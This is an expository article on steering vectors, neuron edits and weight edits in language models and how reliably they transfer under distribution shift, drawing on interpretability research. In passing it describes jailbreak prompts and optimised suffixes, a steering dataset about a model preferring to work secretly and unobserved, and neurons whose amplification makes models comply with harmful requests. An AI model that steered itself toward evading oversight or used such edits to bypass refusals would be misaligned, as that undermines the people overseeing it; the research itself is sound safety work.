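# Representation edits and neuron edits in language models under distribution shift

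## What is being edited, and what counts as reliable under distribution shift?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually change how a model behaves by rewording its prompt or by training it further, which alters many of its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Researchers can also edit a few internal quantities directly, by adding a vector to the model's internal state, changing the activity of single neurons, or rewriting a small part of a weight matrix.

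People build such an edit from a sample of text, say a few hundred English multiple-choice questions, and then use it on text with a different system message, topic or language. This difference between the inputs used to build an edit and the inputs it is later used on is a distribution shift. A common view is that adding a vector is more reliable under such shifts than changing a neuron, because the vector acts on a pattern spread over many neurons. Much of that view goes back to *Representation Engineering* by Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023). Whether it is right depends on what each edit does inside the network and on how we define reliability.

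### Three edits

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, carries one vector h, called the residual stream, for each token. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner et al., 2023) describes how h starts as an encoding of the token and then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from h and adds the result to it. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts h into a score for every possible next token.

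The neurons are in the feed-forward block. Neuron j computes a number, its activation aⱼ, from the current h, and has an output vector wⱼ with the same number of entries as h. The block adds the sum a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … over all its neurons to the residual stream. The activations change from token to token, while the output vectors stay fixed after training.

(The word has a looser use as well. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, count the output of any single dimension of any component as a neuron, so that a layer of the older model BERT has 768 of them. On that usage one entry of the residual stream is a neuron too, and some studies of "neuron edits" turn out to be edits of that sort.)

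Steering adds a chosen vector v to the residual stream at some layer while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the edit, and a negative α reverses its direction. Neither α nor v depends on the input, so every prompt gets the same edit. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation, since the formula ignores how much of the behaviour the model already shows in a given context. A model that is about to refuse and one that is about to comply are pushed equally far towards refusal, so they end up with different levels of refusal.

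For a neuron edit, raise the activation of neuron j by an amount δ:

aⱼ ← aⱼ + δ

The block's sum then changes by δwⱼ, and in the usual design the residual stream changes by the same amount, h ← h + δwⱼ. This is the steering formula with wⱼ in place of v. Because wⱼ generally has non-zero entries across the dimensions of h, later layers receive a single-neuron edit as a shift along a direction, just as they receive a steering vector. Calling one edit "local" and the other "distributed" tends to hide this similarity. The difference is that an experimenter can choose any direction for v, while training has already fixed the direction of wⱼ. Editing several neurons allows combinations of their output vectors, but the experimenter must then choose which neurons to edit. Sajjad and colleagues point out that finding the right group by switching neurons off would require trying every combination,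 which is computationally infeasible for large networks.

Some neuron edits add a vector whose size varies with the input. Setting aⱼ to a fixed value c adds (c − aⱼ)wⱼ, which depends on how active the neuron already was. Setting aⱼ to zero, known as ablation, removes aⱼwⱼ, so it does nothing on inputs where the neuron was already inactive. An ablation can therefore lose its effect on new inputs if the neuron no longer activates on them.

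A weight edit changes the model for good. In its simplest form, with rank one, it adds to a weight matrix W the product of a column vector u and a row vector kᵀ:

W ← W + ukᵀ

Given an input x, the edited matrix returns Wx + u(k·x) instead of Wx. The change is always in the direction u, and its size is proportional to the dot product k·x, which measures how far x points along k. If an editor scales k so that k·x = 1 on the prompt used to build the edit, a paraphrase with k·x = 0.7 gets 70% of the intended change, and an unrelated prompt with k·x = 0.02 gets almost none. This selectivity helps when an editor wants to change one fact and leave the others alone, but it also means a rewording that moves x far enough away from k switches the edit off.

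Representation edits can also depend on the input. Zou and colleagues use two operations besides plain addition. Projection removes the part of h that lies along v, h ← h − (h·v/‖v‖²)v. A piece-wise rule adds v if h already points towards v and subtracts it if h points away, which amplifies a distinction the model already makes. They also compute a fresh vector for every input by running it under two opposed instructions and subtracting one set of activations from the other. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the fresh vectors raised the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat from 35.9% to 54.0%, while one fixed vector reached 42.4%. The fresh-vector method needs more than three times the computation. Finally, they train small low-rank additions to the attention weights that move the model's activations towards a steered target. This method edits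 the weights in order to change the representation, so it belongs to both categories.

### Building a steering vector by subtraction

Most steering vectors come from a difference in means. For example, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) uses data for strengthening a model's belief that no human is watching. In one item, the prompt asks whether the model would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved", and offers (A) for no and (B) for yes.

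One runs the model on this prompt twice, with B filled in as the answer and then with A, and each time records h at the answer letter in a chosen layer. Subtracting the A vector from the B vector cancels most of what the two runs share, such as the topic and the layout of the question. What remains includes the difference between agreeing and disagreeing. It also includes the difference between the letters B and A, which nobody wants. The remedy is to assign the letters at random and to average over many pairs:

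v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

Here xᵢ⁺ is the i-th prompt with the answer that shows the behaviour, xᵢ⁻ is the same prompt with the other answer, and N is the number of pairs. Turner and colleagues used a single pair of prompts, such as one expressing love and one expressing hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky and colleagues, 2023) used hundreds of varied pairs to reduce the noise, and most later tests use this version.

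Averaging removes only the differences that vary at random. If the positive answers are also consistently more formal than the negative ones, v will include formality along with the behaviour, and adding more pairs of the same kind won't remove it. On the original inputs, the formality component may be harmless or even help. On new inputs, where formality and the behaviour are no longer correlated, it pushes in an arbitrary direction. Tan and colleagues suspect that their vectors picked up spurious factors like this.

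The layer, the token position and the strength remain free choices. Tan and colleagues tried every layer on held-out data and chose layer 13 for Llama-2-7b-Chat and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. When the purpose is to test a vector on new inputs, these choices have to be made before the test, because tuning them on the new inputs would hide part of the shift's effect. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) fixes the direction, layer, position and strength before evaluation on any test format.

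### What can shift

"Distribution shift" covers changes that have little in common. Tan and colleagues study changes of instruction. They build a steering vector under an ordinary system message (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) that describes the model as a helpful, honest and concise assistant. They then add a line, either in the system message or before the question, stating that the model believes humans are, or are not, watching it. The question stays the same, but the vector's effect is now combined with or opposed by an explicit instruction. In some tests, they build the vector with a system message that encourages the behaviour and test it with user text that discourages it.

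A change of topic or domain alters what the text is about but not the instructions. Zou and colleagues, for example, look for a direction that marks memorised text, once using famous quotations and once using the opening lines of famous books, and test each direction on the other set. A change of language keeps the meaning but replaces nearly every token, as when a vector built on English prompts is applied to the same requests in Hindi. A change of format keeps the content and language but relabels the answer options or has the model write a paragraph instead of picking a letter. The change to written answers matters because Tan and colleagues measure everything on multiple-choice questions, while conceding that open-ended writing is the setting of ultimate interest.

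Adversarial wording differs somewhat from other shifts because someone has searched for words that have a particular effect on the model. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. It may be a short instruction in plain English telling the model how to start its answer, or a nonsense string that an optimisation program found. Good average behaviour on ordinary new text gives little assurance against such prompts, since an attacker looks for the cases where that behaviour fails. A prompt that hints at a wrong answer is a mild form of adversarial wording.

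Real distribution shifts combine these kinds of change. For example, a translated multiple-choice question usually has different option labels too, so if the edit fails, we can't tell from the failure alone which change caused it.

### Measuring what carries over

On new inputs, the signal may no longer be readable, the edit may lose its effect, or its side effects may grow, and each can happen without the others. Readability is the easiest to test, by checking whether the dot product of h with a direction still sorts new examples correctly, but it is the least informative about control. Zou and colleagues compared five ways of finding a direction for how pleasant a described situation is. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, gave the direction that sorted situations best, but pushing along that direction changed the model's writing little or not at all. The difference in means did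 best across all their tests combined.

The usual measure of an edit's effect is a slope. Tan and colleagues take the model's logits (its raw scores before conversion to probabilities) for two answers and subtract the unwanted answer's logit from the wanted one's. They record this difference at seven steering strengths α between −1.5 and 1.5 and fit a straight line, whose slope is the steerability. A slope of 2.0 means that increasing α by one raises this difference by two logits. A slope of zero means the vector has no useful effect, and a negative slope means it shifts the model toward the unwanted answer.

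Relative steerability compares a transferred vector with one built on the new inputs themselves:

relative steerability = slope of the transferred vector ÷ slope of the native vector, both measured on the new inputs

Suppose the unsteered model has a gap of 0.5 on a new set of prompts. With a vector built on those prompts, the gap rises to 2.5 at α = 1 and falls to −1.5 at α = −1, a slope of 2.0. With a vector built on the old prompts, the gap is 1.7 at α = 1 and −0.7 at α = −1, a slope of 1.2. Relative steerability is 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6.

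Dividing the transferred vector's slope by the native vector's slope separates two losses that a before-and-after comparison would combine. Suppose the transferred vector's slope falls from 3.0 on its original inputs to 1.2 on the new prompts, a loss of 1.8. The native vector, made for the new prompts by the same method, reaches only 2.0 on them. So 1.0 of the loss comes from the new prompts being harder to steer, and the other 0.8 comes from using a vector made for different inputs.

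The ratio becomes meaningless when the native slope is close to zero, so Tan and colleagues leave out cases where that slope is below 0.25. A longer vector also has a stronger effect at the same α, so they rescale all vectors to a common length before comparing them. The ratio also depends on the scale used to measure behaviour. If the example above is converted into probabilities between the two answers, the native vector at α = 1 raises the probability of the wanted answer from 62% to 92%, and the transferred vector raises it to 85%. On that scale the ratio is about 0.77 instead of 0.6.

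A worse trap lies in the averaging. Here are invented slopes for two transferred vectors, P and Q, on the same four inputs:

| Input | Slope with P | Slope with Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | −3.2 | 1.0 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Both vectors have a steerability of 1.2 and a relative steerability of 0.6, given a native slope of 2.0. Input 4 is anti-steerable under P, meaning the edit makes the wanted answer less likely. If the model gave that answer with a probability of 62%, P at α = 1 would lower it to about 6%. Anyone relying on the edit for safety would much prefer Q, but these averages don't distinguish the two. Tan and colleagues found some inputs with negative slopes for every behaviour they evaluated, so the problem is not limited to this example.

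Two terms from work on factual edits apply here too. Efficacy is whether an edit changes what it should, and specificity is whether it leaves everything else alone. Zou and colleagues illustrate both by steering LLaMA-2-Chat-13B to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The steered model still places the tower in Rome when asked in a different way, and it still places the Louvre in Paris. Steerability measures only efficacy. A vector could have a relative steerability of 1.0 in a new language and still ruin the model's answers to unrelated questions there, so specificity needs its own test on the new inputs. A control with a meaningless vector of the same length also helps, because any large enough disturbance will change a model's output somehow. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* uses random vectors for this control.

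### What Zou and colleagues claimed

Zou and colleagues borrow their central contrast from neuroscience, where one tradition explains cognition through neurons and their connections, and another through patterns of activity across populations of neurons. They place mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks from neurons and circuits upwards, in the first tradition, and present their own "top-down" work on representations as a counterpart to the second. In an appendix, they call bottom-up approaches flawed for controlling complex systems, because changing a small mechanism often has diffuse and unexpected effects on the rest of the system. This is the closest they come to saying that representation edits are more dependable than neuron edits. They support it with general reasoning about complex systems and an analogy with safety engineering, but no experiment.

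The robustness experiments they do report vary in strength. Some test only reading representations, not editing them. In the chat model Vicuna-13B, a direction built from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions distinguished the two kinds with over 90% accuracy, and continued to do so under jailbreaks that made the model comply. They also report that misleading hints in the prompt reduce the accuracy of such readings less than that of the model's stated judgements. Their tables mostly support this, with exceptions. On TruthfulQA, for example, the standard reading of the smallest LLaMA-2-Chat model lost about 30% of its accuracy and the stated judgements lost about 15%, though the reading was still more accurate.

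Other experiments tested control by giving Vicuna 500 new instructions, half of them harmful. The unedited model refused 65% of the harmful ones under a hand-written jailbreak and 16% under an optimised nonsense suffix. Adding the harmfulness vector raised those figures to 78% and 81%, and the piece-wise rule raised them to 84% and 83%. However, on prompts without a jailbreak, the edits also reduced the share of harmless instructions that the model followed, from 94% to 86% with the added vector and to 88% with the piece-wise rule.

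The memorisation experiment would look to me like the paper's best evidence of transfer between domains if the sample were larger than a hundred or so quotations. The unedited LLaMA-2-13B completed 89.3% of them word for word. Subtracting the direction built on other quotations cut this to 47.6%, and subtracting the one built on book openings cut it further, to 37.9%. Shuffled vectors left the rate above 85%. Accuracy on the dates of historical events fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%. A vector made from examples of racial bias also reduced assumptions about gender and occupation, and it still worked when suffixes brought the bias back in a model trained with human feedback. The evidence for that last point consists of sample outputs rather than rates.

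None of these control experiments includes a neuron edit. They compare against an unedited model, a shuffled vector, an earlier steering method, or the effects of ordinary safety training. Later writers who repeat the claim mostly make the same comparison. Tan and colleagues credit Zou's group with showing that steering withstands attacks that break methods based on prompting and fine-tuning. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, writes only that edits to learned representations "might be more robust" than black-box interventions, but a neuron edit is not a black-box intervention either. A fair comparison would tune a neuron edit and a steering vector to the same effect on the original inputs, keep both fixed, and then measure slopes, anti-steerable inputs and side effects on the new inputs.

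## Why might a direction survive a change of inputs that breaks a single neuron?

Zou and colleagues did not test neuron edits alongside their steering vectors, so the claim that directions survive a change of inputs better than single neurons rests mostly on a theory of how networks store concepts. The theory gives good reasons to distrust a single neuron, but it supports steering vectors less strongly, because some of what makes neurons unreliable also affects directions.

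### More features than neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022) trained networks small enough to inspect completely and asked how they could represent more features than they have neurons. A feature here is some property of the input, such as a mention of a particular person. A space of m dimensions can hold only m directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore give every feature its own direction, an arrangement called superposition, if it tolerates some interference. When one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too.

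In the simplest set-up, the network compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and reconstructs x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If every feature is active most of the time, the network keeps only the most important ones, one per dimension. If the features are sparse (usually zero), it stores more features than h has dimensions, such as five in two dimensions. Sparse features seldom interfere because they are seldom active together, and a negative bias b lets the ReLU set small spurious values to zero.

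When the compressed layer has an activation function, features tend to line up with individual neurons, though very sparse features still share them. In one network that had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, some neurons served a single feature at intermediate sparsity and others served several. Many had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for a few others, so their strongest activations seemed to represent one feature while their weaker ones reflected a mix. A label based on such a neuron's strongest activations in one dataset may not fit another, as happened with a BERT neuron whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset.

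Neurons can also be mixed because, as *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) notes, features may be rotated relative to them. Suppose one neuron's activation is a + b and another's is a − b. Neither neuron tracks a by itself, but half their sum is exactly a, so this is the best case for using a direction instead of a single neuron.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real language models. Elhage and colleagues report that clean neurons seem rare in large language models, which fits the theory. They expect superposition and the mixture of clean and mixed neurons to generalise, but they are much less sure that the detailed geometry will.

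### Reading a concept from one neuron or from a hundred

Suppose a hundred neurons each rise by 1 when a concept is present, and each also carries independent interference from other features with a standard deviation of 3. A single neuron then has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.33. The average of all hundred still rises by 1, but its noise has a standard deviation of only 3/√100 = 0.3, so its ratio is 3.3. If the interference follows a bell curve and the threshold is halfway between the mean values with and without the concept, the single neuron correctly indicates whether the concept is present 57% of the time, and the average does so 95% of the time.

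Suppose a new kind of text contains an unfamiliar feature that raises one of the neurons by 3. A detector built on that neuron shifts by three times the signal it is meant to detect, while the average shifts by 0.03. If the neuron stops responding to the concept, the single-neuron detector loses its whole signal, while the average loses 1%. This is the main theoretical reason to expect a direction to survive a shift that breaks a neuron.

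Some evidence suggests that steering vectors have this kind of redundancy. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that randomly zeroing up to about 40% of the entries of a refusal vector preserved most of its effect. These entries are dimensions of the residual stream, not feed-forward neurons. Geometry explains part of this result, because a vector that has lost 40% of its entries at random still has a cosine of about 0.77 with the original. When each vector was reduced to the few entries that contributed most, vectors built by three different methods shared more of these entries than expected by chance, so the signal is spread across many entries, but unevenly.

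### Pushing a concept with one neuron

Let u be the direction, of length 1, along which later layers pick up the concept, and suppose that a neuron's output vector has a cosine of 0.2 with u. To move h by 1 unit along u through this neuron, one has to add a vector of length 1/0.2 = 5. The part of that vector that points elsewhere has length √(5² − 1²) ≈ 4.9. The same arithmetic applies to any edit that adds a vector:

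| Cosine with u | Length needed for 1 unit along u | Length pointing elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The cosine of 0.2 is also only an illustration, but it isn't pessimistic, since two random directions in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative. A steering vector with a higher cosine would do better, but the experimenter doesn't know its cosine in advance.

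The unwanted part of an edit can be harmless on one kind of text and harmful on another. Suppose a later neuron activates when its input exceeds 1, and the unwanted part adds 0.6 to that input. On the original text, the input is usually 0.2 before the edit, so the total is 0.8 and the neuron stays inactive. On new text, the input is 0.5, so the total is 1.1 and the neuron activates, causing a side effect that tests on the original text could easily miss.

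Even an edit exactly along u can have side effects. Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition can occur in the residual stream as well as among neurons, so the concept's direction may overlap with those of other features. Braun cites a case from Zou and colleagues in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Errors that all the neurons share

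The averaging argument depends heavily on the interference being independent across neurons. If the interference in every pair of the hundred neurons has a correlation of 0.1, the noise in their average rises from 0.3 to 0.99 and the signal-to-noise ratio drops from 3.3 to 1.0. Adding more neurons can't raise the ratio above about 1.05. Superposition makes such correlations likely, because one unrelated feature usually feeds into many neurons. An experimenter who knew how the neurons vary together could choose weights that cancel some of the shared interference, but a difference in means uses only the averages of the two groups.

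An attacker can search for inputs on which the interference adds up. Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed in their toy networks, vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen input changes more than tripled. They hesitate to attribute adversarial examples in real models to superposition, since other explanations exist.

A confound in the extraction data, such as the formality that can be included in a difference in means, is worse than correlated noise. Suppose each of the hundred neurons also rises by 2 for formal text, and that formality and the concept always occur together in that data. Averaged over the neurons, examples with and without the concept then differ by 3, with noise of 0.3, so a threshold at 1.5 separates them almost perfectly. On new inputs, informal text with the concept scores about 1 and formal text without it scores about 2, so both are misclassified.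 With ten thousand neurons, the detector would make the same mistakes more consistently.

Tan and colleagues randomly assigned A and B, and also Yes and No where those were the answers, which should have cancelled anything in their vectors that depended only on the letter or word. But the vectors still moved the model towards the wanted answer more easily when that answer had a particular letter, which was B in a dataset about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and A in one about the model's awareness of being a language model. The vectors also tended to work better when the wanted answer was Yes. In some datasets, these factors explained much of the variation between inputs. The vectors may encode these factors despite the random assignment, or the effect of a fixed vector may depend on the rest of the prompt.

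A confound present in every training pair also makes the individual training differences point the same way, so Braun's finding that steering works more reliably when they agree doesn't remove the difficulty. Sometimes the model may not have a separate direction for the intended feature. Elhage and colleagues found that when two features, a and b, always occurred together in the toy networks and there was no room for both, the network kept a single direction for their sum, (a + b)/√2. In a model that has done this, no vector can strengthen a without b, which becomes a problem on text where a appears alone.

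### Local and global linearity

A direction can also be right for the original inputs and wrong elsewhere without any confound. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues distinguish local from global linearity. Local linearity means that close to a given activation, behaviour changes in proportion to movement along a fixed direction. Global linearity means that a single direction works throughout activation space. The linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode features as directions, makes this stronger claim. Any smooth function is locally linear in a small enough neighbourhood, so success on the original kind of input is weak evidence that a direction will work elsewhere. (Tan and colleagues attribute local linearity to all continuous functions, but continuity alone does not guarantee it.)

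Suppose a behaviour score is s = xy, where steering changes x, and y depends on the context. Adding 1 to x changes the score by y. If y is close to 1 throughout the original data, the edit appears to have a constant effect. In a context where y = 0, the edit does nothing, and where y = −1, it lowers the score, which is one way an input could be anti-steerable.

Tan and colleagues write that steering vectors can generalise well only if the global linearity claim is true. They add that this may not be enough, because people may not recognise a linearly represented concept, or steering methods may be unable to extract it. Requiring global linearity looks too strong for any particular shift, since the direction has to hold only on the inputs involved. Tan and colleagues also mention two frameworks that allow linearity to be local without being global: the work on toy models and *Interpreting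 Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), which divides activation space into regions, in each of which the network behaves like a single linear map plus a constant.

The toy models suggest that a direction could look better on a narrow set of inputs than it is. Elhage and colleagues found that features which often occur together tend to get perpendicular directions, while features that rarely occur together can overlap. The features active on a narrow range of text can therefore seem free of superposition. Elhage and colleagues warn that such "local bases" are unlikely to give an account that holds off distribution, where new combinations of features may activate overlapping directions together. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, similarly treat interference as a central obstacle to moving from explaining one example to understanding the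 whole model.

Braun breaks the linear hypothesis into several properties. A direction may track a feature in some contexts, keep its meaning across contexts and languages, represent the feature's strength by distance along it, and be perpendicular to other features' directions. Reading a concept on familiar inputs requires only the first property, while transfer to new inputs requires the second. Braun thinks transformers almost certainly don't encode every feature with all of these properties, but that some features come close enough over a useful range.

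At least one experiment found internal variables that kept their role when the inputs changed. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) gave the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca a price and asked it to answer yes only if the price lay between two bounds. They looked for a subspace of h that held the answer to an intermediate question, such as whether the price was above the lower bound. They tested each candidate by copying its contents from one prompt's run into another's and checking whether the model gave the expected answer. A subspace found with bounds of $5.49 and $8.49 passed this test 94% of the time with those bounds and 95% with bounds of $2.51 and $5.51. A pair of variables, one for each bound, scored 86% on the original prompts and 83% both with irrelevant text in front and with True and False as the answers instead of Yes and No. With the new answer words,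 accuracy dropped mainly in the last few layers at the final token, so a subspace taken from there would have transferred poorly.

These figures are the best across all the layers and token positions tested, so they are slightly inflated, but the overall pattern of scores also stayed similar. Each variable took up 5–10% of the 4,096 dimensions, roughly 200 to 400, so the result concerns subspaces much larger than a single steering direction. In a control using a randomly initialised network of the same size, the search still found subspaces that scored up to 69%, about the score from always guessing the most common answer, but their scores fell to zero on the changed inputs. Wu and colleagues did not test single neurons under the same changes.

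### Pushes beyond the trained range

Even along a good direction, an edit that is too strong can do damage. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both the intended effect and the damage as they increased the strength of an edit. They paired each question with two answers, one showing the target concept and one showing its opposite. They define preference as the log-odds of the first answer against the second, and utility as the log-odds of giving either answer against giving anything else. In Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, preference rose linearly while the edit was weak, then levelled off. Utility was highest with almost no edit and declined as the edit grew stronger, whether positive or negative. Steering vectors, low-rank weight additions and direct changes to feed-forward weights produced similarly shaped curves.

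Xu and colleagues suggest that ordinary text keeps activations within a limited region, which later layers learned to process, and that strong edits push them outside it. They assume that such a region exists and then fit curves to the data, so the close fit supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. If they are right, new inputs could start nearer the region's edge, where an edit strength chosen on the original text would be too large. Editing the single neuron in the cosine example would also push activations out of the region sooner than editing along a well-aligned vector, because the neuron needs a push five times as long for the same effect.

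Superposition offers a more specific mechanism. Suppose the cosine between two features' directions is 0.05. Pushing 2 units along the first adds 0.1 to the second, which a later threshold of 0.2 filters out. Pushing 10 units adds 0.5, which exceeds the threshold.

It is hard to define when an edited state is out of range. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove under certain assumptions that a steered state almost surely matches no state that any prompt can produce. Prompts are countable, so the states they produce are separate points in a continuous space, and a steered state almost always falls between them. This is true of tiny, harmless edits as well as ruinous ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) instead classifies edits by their consequences: some take the model outside its natural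 distribution without doing harm, while others activate hidden pathways that trigger otherwise dormant behaviour. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that real networks provide no ground truth about which successful edits work for the right reason. An edit that works through an unusual pathway could pass every test on its original inputs and still fail on new ones.

Normalisation layers, which rescale h before each block uses it, may give some protection. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026), a study of models that generate audio, argues that these layers bring disturbed activations back towards the statistics of training. But rescaling restores only the length of h, not its direction. If h has length 10 and steering adds a perpendicular vector of length 30, the sum has length 31.6. After rescaling to 10, the original content has shrunk to about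 3.2 and the added part is about 9.5. Stronger steering brings the added part closer to 10 but never past it. This alone would make the intended effect level off while the original content keeps shrinking.

Other researchers try to keep edited activations within the range that the model naturally produces. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) moves activations along a curved path learned from the model's activations instead of in a straight line. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a separate model of natural activations and uses it to guide steering.

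### One unit against many

The cosine example used a single neuron, but with several neurons the unwanted parts can cancel. Suppose two neurons' output vectors each have a cosine of 0.2 with u, and their remaining parts point in exactly opposite directions. Adding a length of 2.5 through each neuron moves h by 1 unit along u and in no other direction. Such a pair is improbable, but dividing the same movement equally among a hundred neurons with that cosine, whose remaining parts are perpendicular to one another, would cut the unwanted length from 4.9 to 0.49. A feed-forward block usually has more neurons than h has dimensions, so an experimenter who can adjust all of them can normally reproduce any steering vector exactly.

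An edit's robustness to a change of inputs may therefore depend on whether it changes one unit or many, regardless of whether those units are neurons or dimensions of the residual stream. A small set may be enough, since *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which restricting an edit to a subset of neurons improved steering.

Neurons may also mix fewer features than they appear to. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two quantities computed from its input, and it can be positive or negative. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows that a strongly active neuron responds mainly to one input direction when its activation is positive and to another, roughly perpendicular one when it is negative. The neuron's output vector also reverses with the sign. Treating the two signs as one feature hides this separation, and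 an edit that scales the neuron on every input alters both. After separating the signs, the paper compares neurons with the features of transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate a feed-forward block, and concludes that many transcoder features are neurons "in disguise".

Cancelling side effects does not remove confounds, though. If an experimenter picks neurons by comparing their responses to formal examples with the concept and informal examples without it, the chosen neurons will also respond to formality, as would a steering vector built from those examples.

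## Do individual neurons keep their role on new kinds of input?

If most neurons take part in several features, a label that fits a neuron on one kind of text should often fail on another. The best-known example is in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, for which Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT and looked at the sentences that activated each unit most. For unit 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about what songs mean. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each of these datasets would have supported a confident label for the unit, but the three labels would be unrelated.

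(Unit 221 is a neuron only in the looser sense. It is one entry of BERT's final-layer vector for a marker token, which stands for the sentence as a whole.)

Many other units behaved the same way. Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained the sentences that most activated a unit or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the units' sets, but in only 14% of the random sets. Each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

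The figure was 82% for randomly chosen directions, so the illusion affects directions as much as single units. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain it by the layout of BERT's activation space, where sentences with similar content lie close together and each dataset has its own region. The ten sentences furthest along any direction often come from one cluster and therefore share a theme, even if the direction is unrelated to it.

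This led them to distinguish global from dataset-level directions. A direction is global for a concept if moving along it from any starting point leads to more sentences with that concept. A dataset-level direction has this property only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie. To look for both, they sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by a unit's activation and tested whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. In any single dataset, 23–30% of unit-word pairs passed this test, but only 1.9% passed in all four. A pair would pass by chance in one dataset 1.7% of the time and almost never in all four, so some global directions do seem to exist. The words that passed most often were common ones such as "can", "is" and "she".

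A steering vector built from one dataset could easily be a dataset-level direction, and Bolukbasi and colleagues warn against using directions to reduce bias in sentence models without checking them on several datasets. Their random directions are a harsh comparison for steering vectors, though, because a difference in means is computed from labelled examples of a concept, so nobody has to guess its meaning from ten sentences. They also didn't edit the model. Unit 221 computed the same function of its input throughout, but its label failed on new text. An editor who chooses a neuron for its measured effect doesn't need the label to be right.

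### Neurons that predict false answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, started from a behaviour and looked for neurons that predict it. The behaviour was hallucination, meaning a fluent answer that is false. They took general-knowledge questions from the dataset TriviaQA, sampled ten answers to each, and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without admitting ignorance. For every feed-forward neuron, they then measured its share of its block's output at the tokens of the answer:

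contribution of neuron j = ‖aⱼwⱼ‖ / ‖a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …‖

Because this score uses lengths, it ignores the sign of the activation. Finally, they trained a logistic regression to recognise the answer tokens of false answers from these scores, with an L1 penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights are the hallucination neurons. In the six models tested, the classifiers used between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 feed-forward neurons.

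The classifiers also worked on biomedical questions from the dataset BioASQ, where they told true from false answers with an accuracy of 66.0–75.5%, against 52.8–66.9% for classifiers built on the same number of random neurons. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, they scored between 72% and 97% for five models but only 43.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, which was worse than with random neurons. For Mistral-7B, the classifier scored 91.1%, but one built on random neurons scored 80.9%, so part of the higher score may reflect something easier to detect than hallucination.

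Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and tested the models on tasks unlike trivia: questions with false premises, passages containing misinformation, users who wrongly disputed a correct answer, and harmful requests. The models generally became more compliant as the factor increased. The neurons may therefore affect a general tendency to go along with the user, which includes making up answers. This is the most encouraging result about these neurons under distribution shift, since an edit built on trivia changed behaviour on four other tasks.

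In Gemma-3-4B, agreement with users' wrong corrections rose and then fell as the scaling factor grew, perhaps because strong scaling pushed activations outside their usual range. Gao and colleagues say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough for effective control, because reducing hallucinations has to be balanced against keeping the model useful.

### Moving the classifier to other domains

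Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, selected neurons separately in six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. They used 1,000 questions per domain and five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and tested each domain's classifier on all six domains. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. The drop ranged from 0.160 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini across the five models.

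Vaddi and Vaddi describe the drop in the average from 0.783 to 0.563 as a loss of about 28% of the classifier's discriminative power. Measured from chance, the loss is 78%, because the margin above 0.5 shrinks from 0.283 to 0.063. Code lowers both averages, since even the classifiers trained on code reached only 0.585 on it. Without code, the averages are 0.823 and 0.590, so code doesn't account for the gap.

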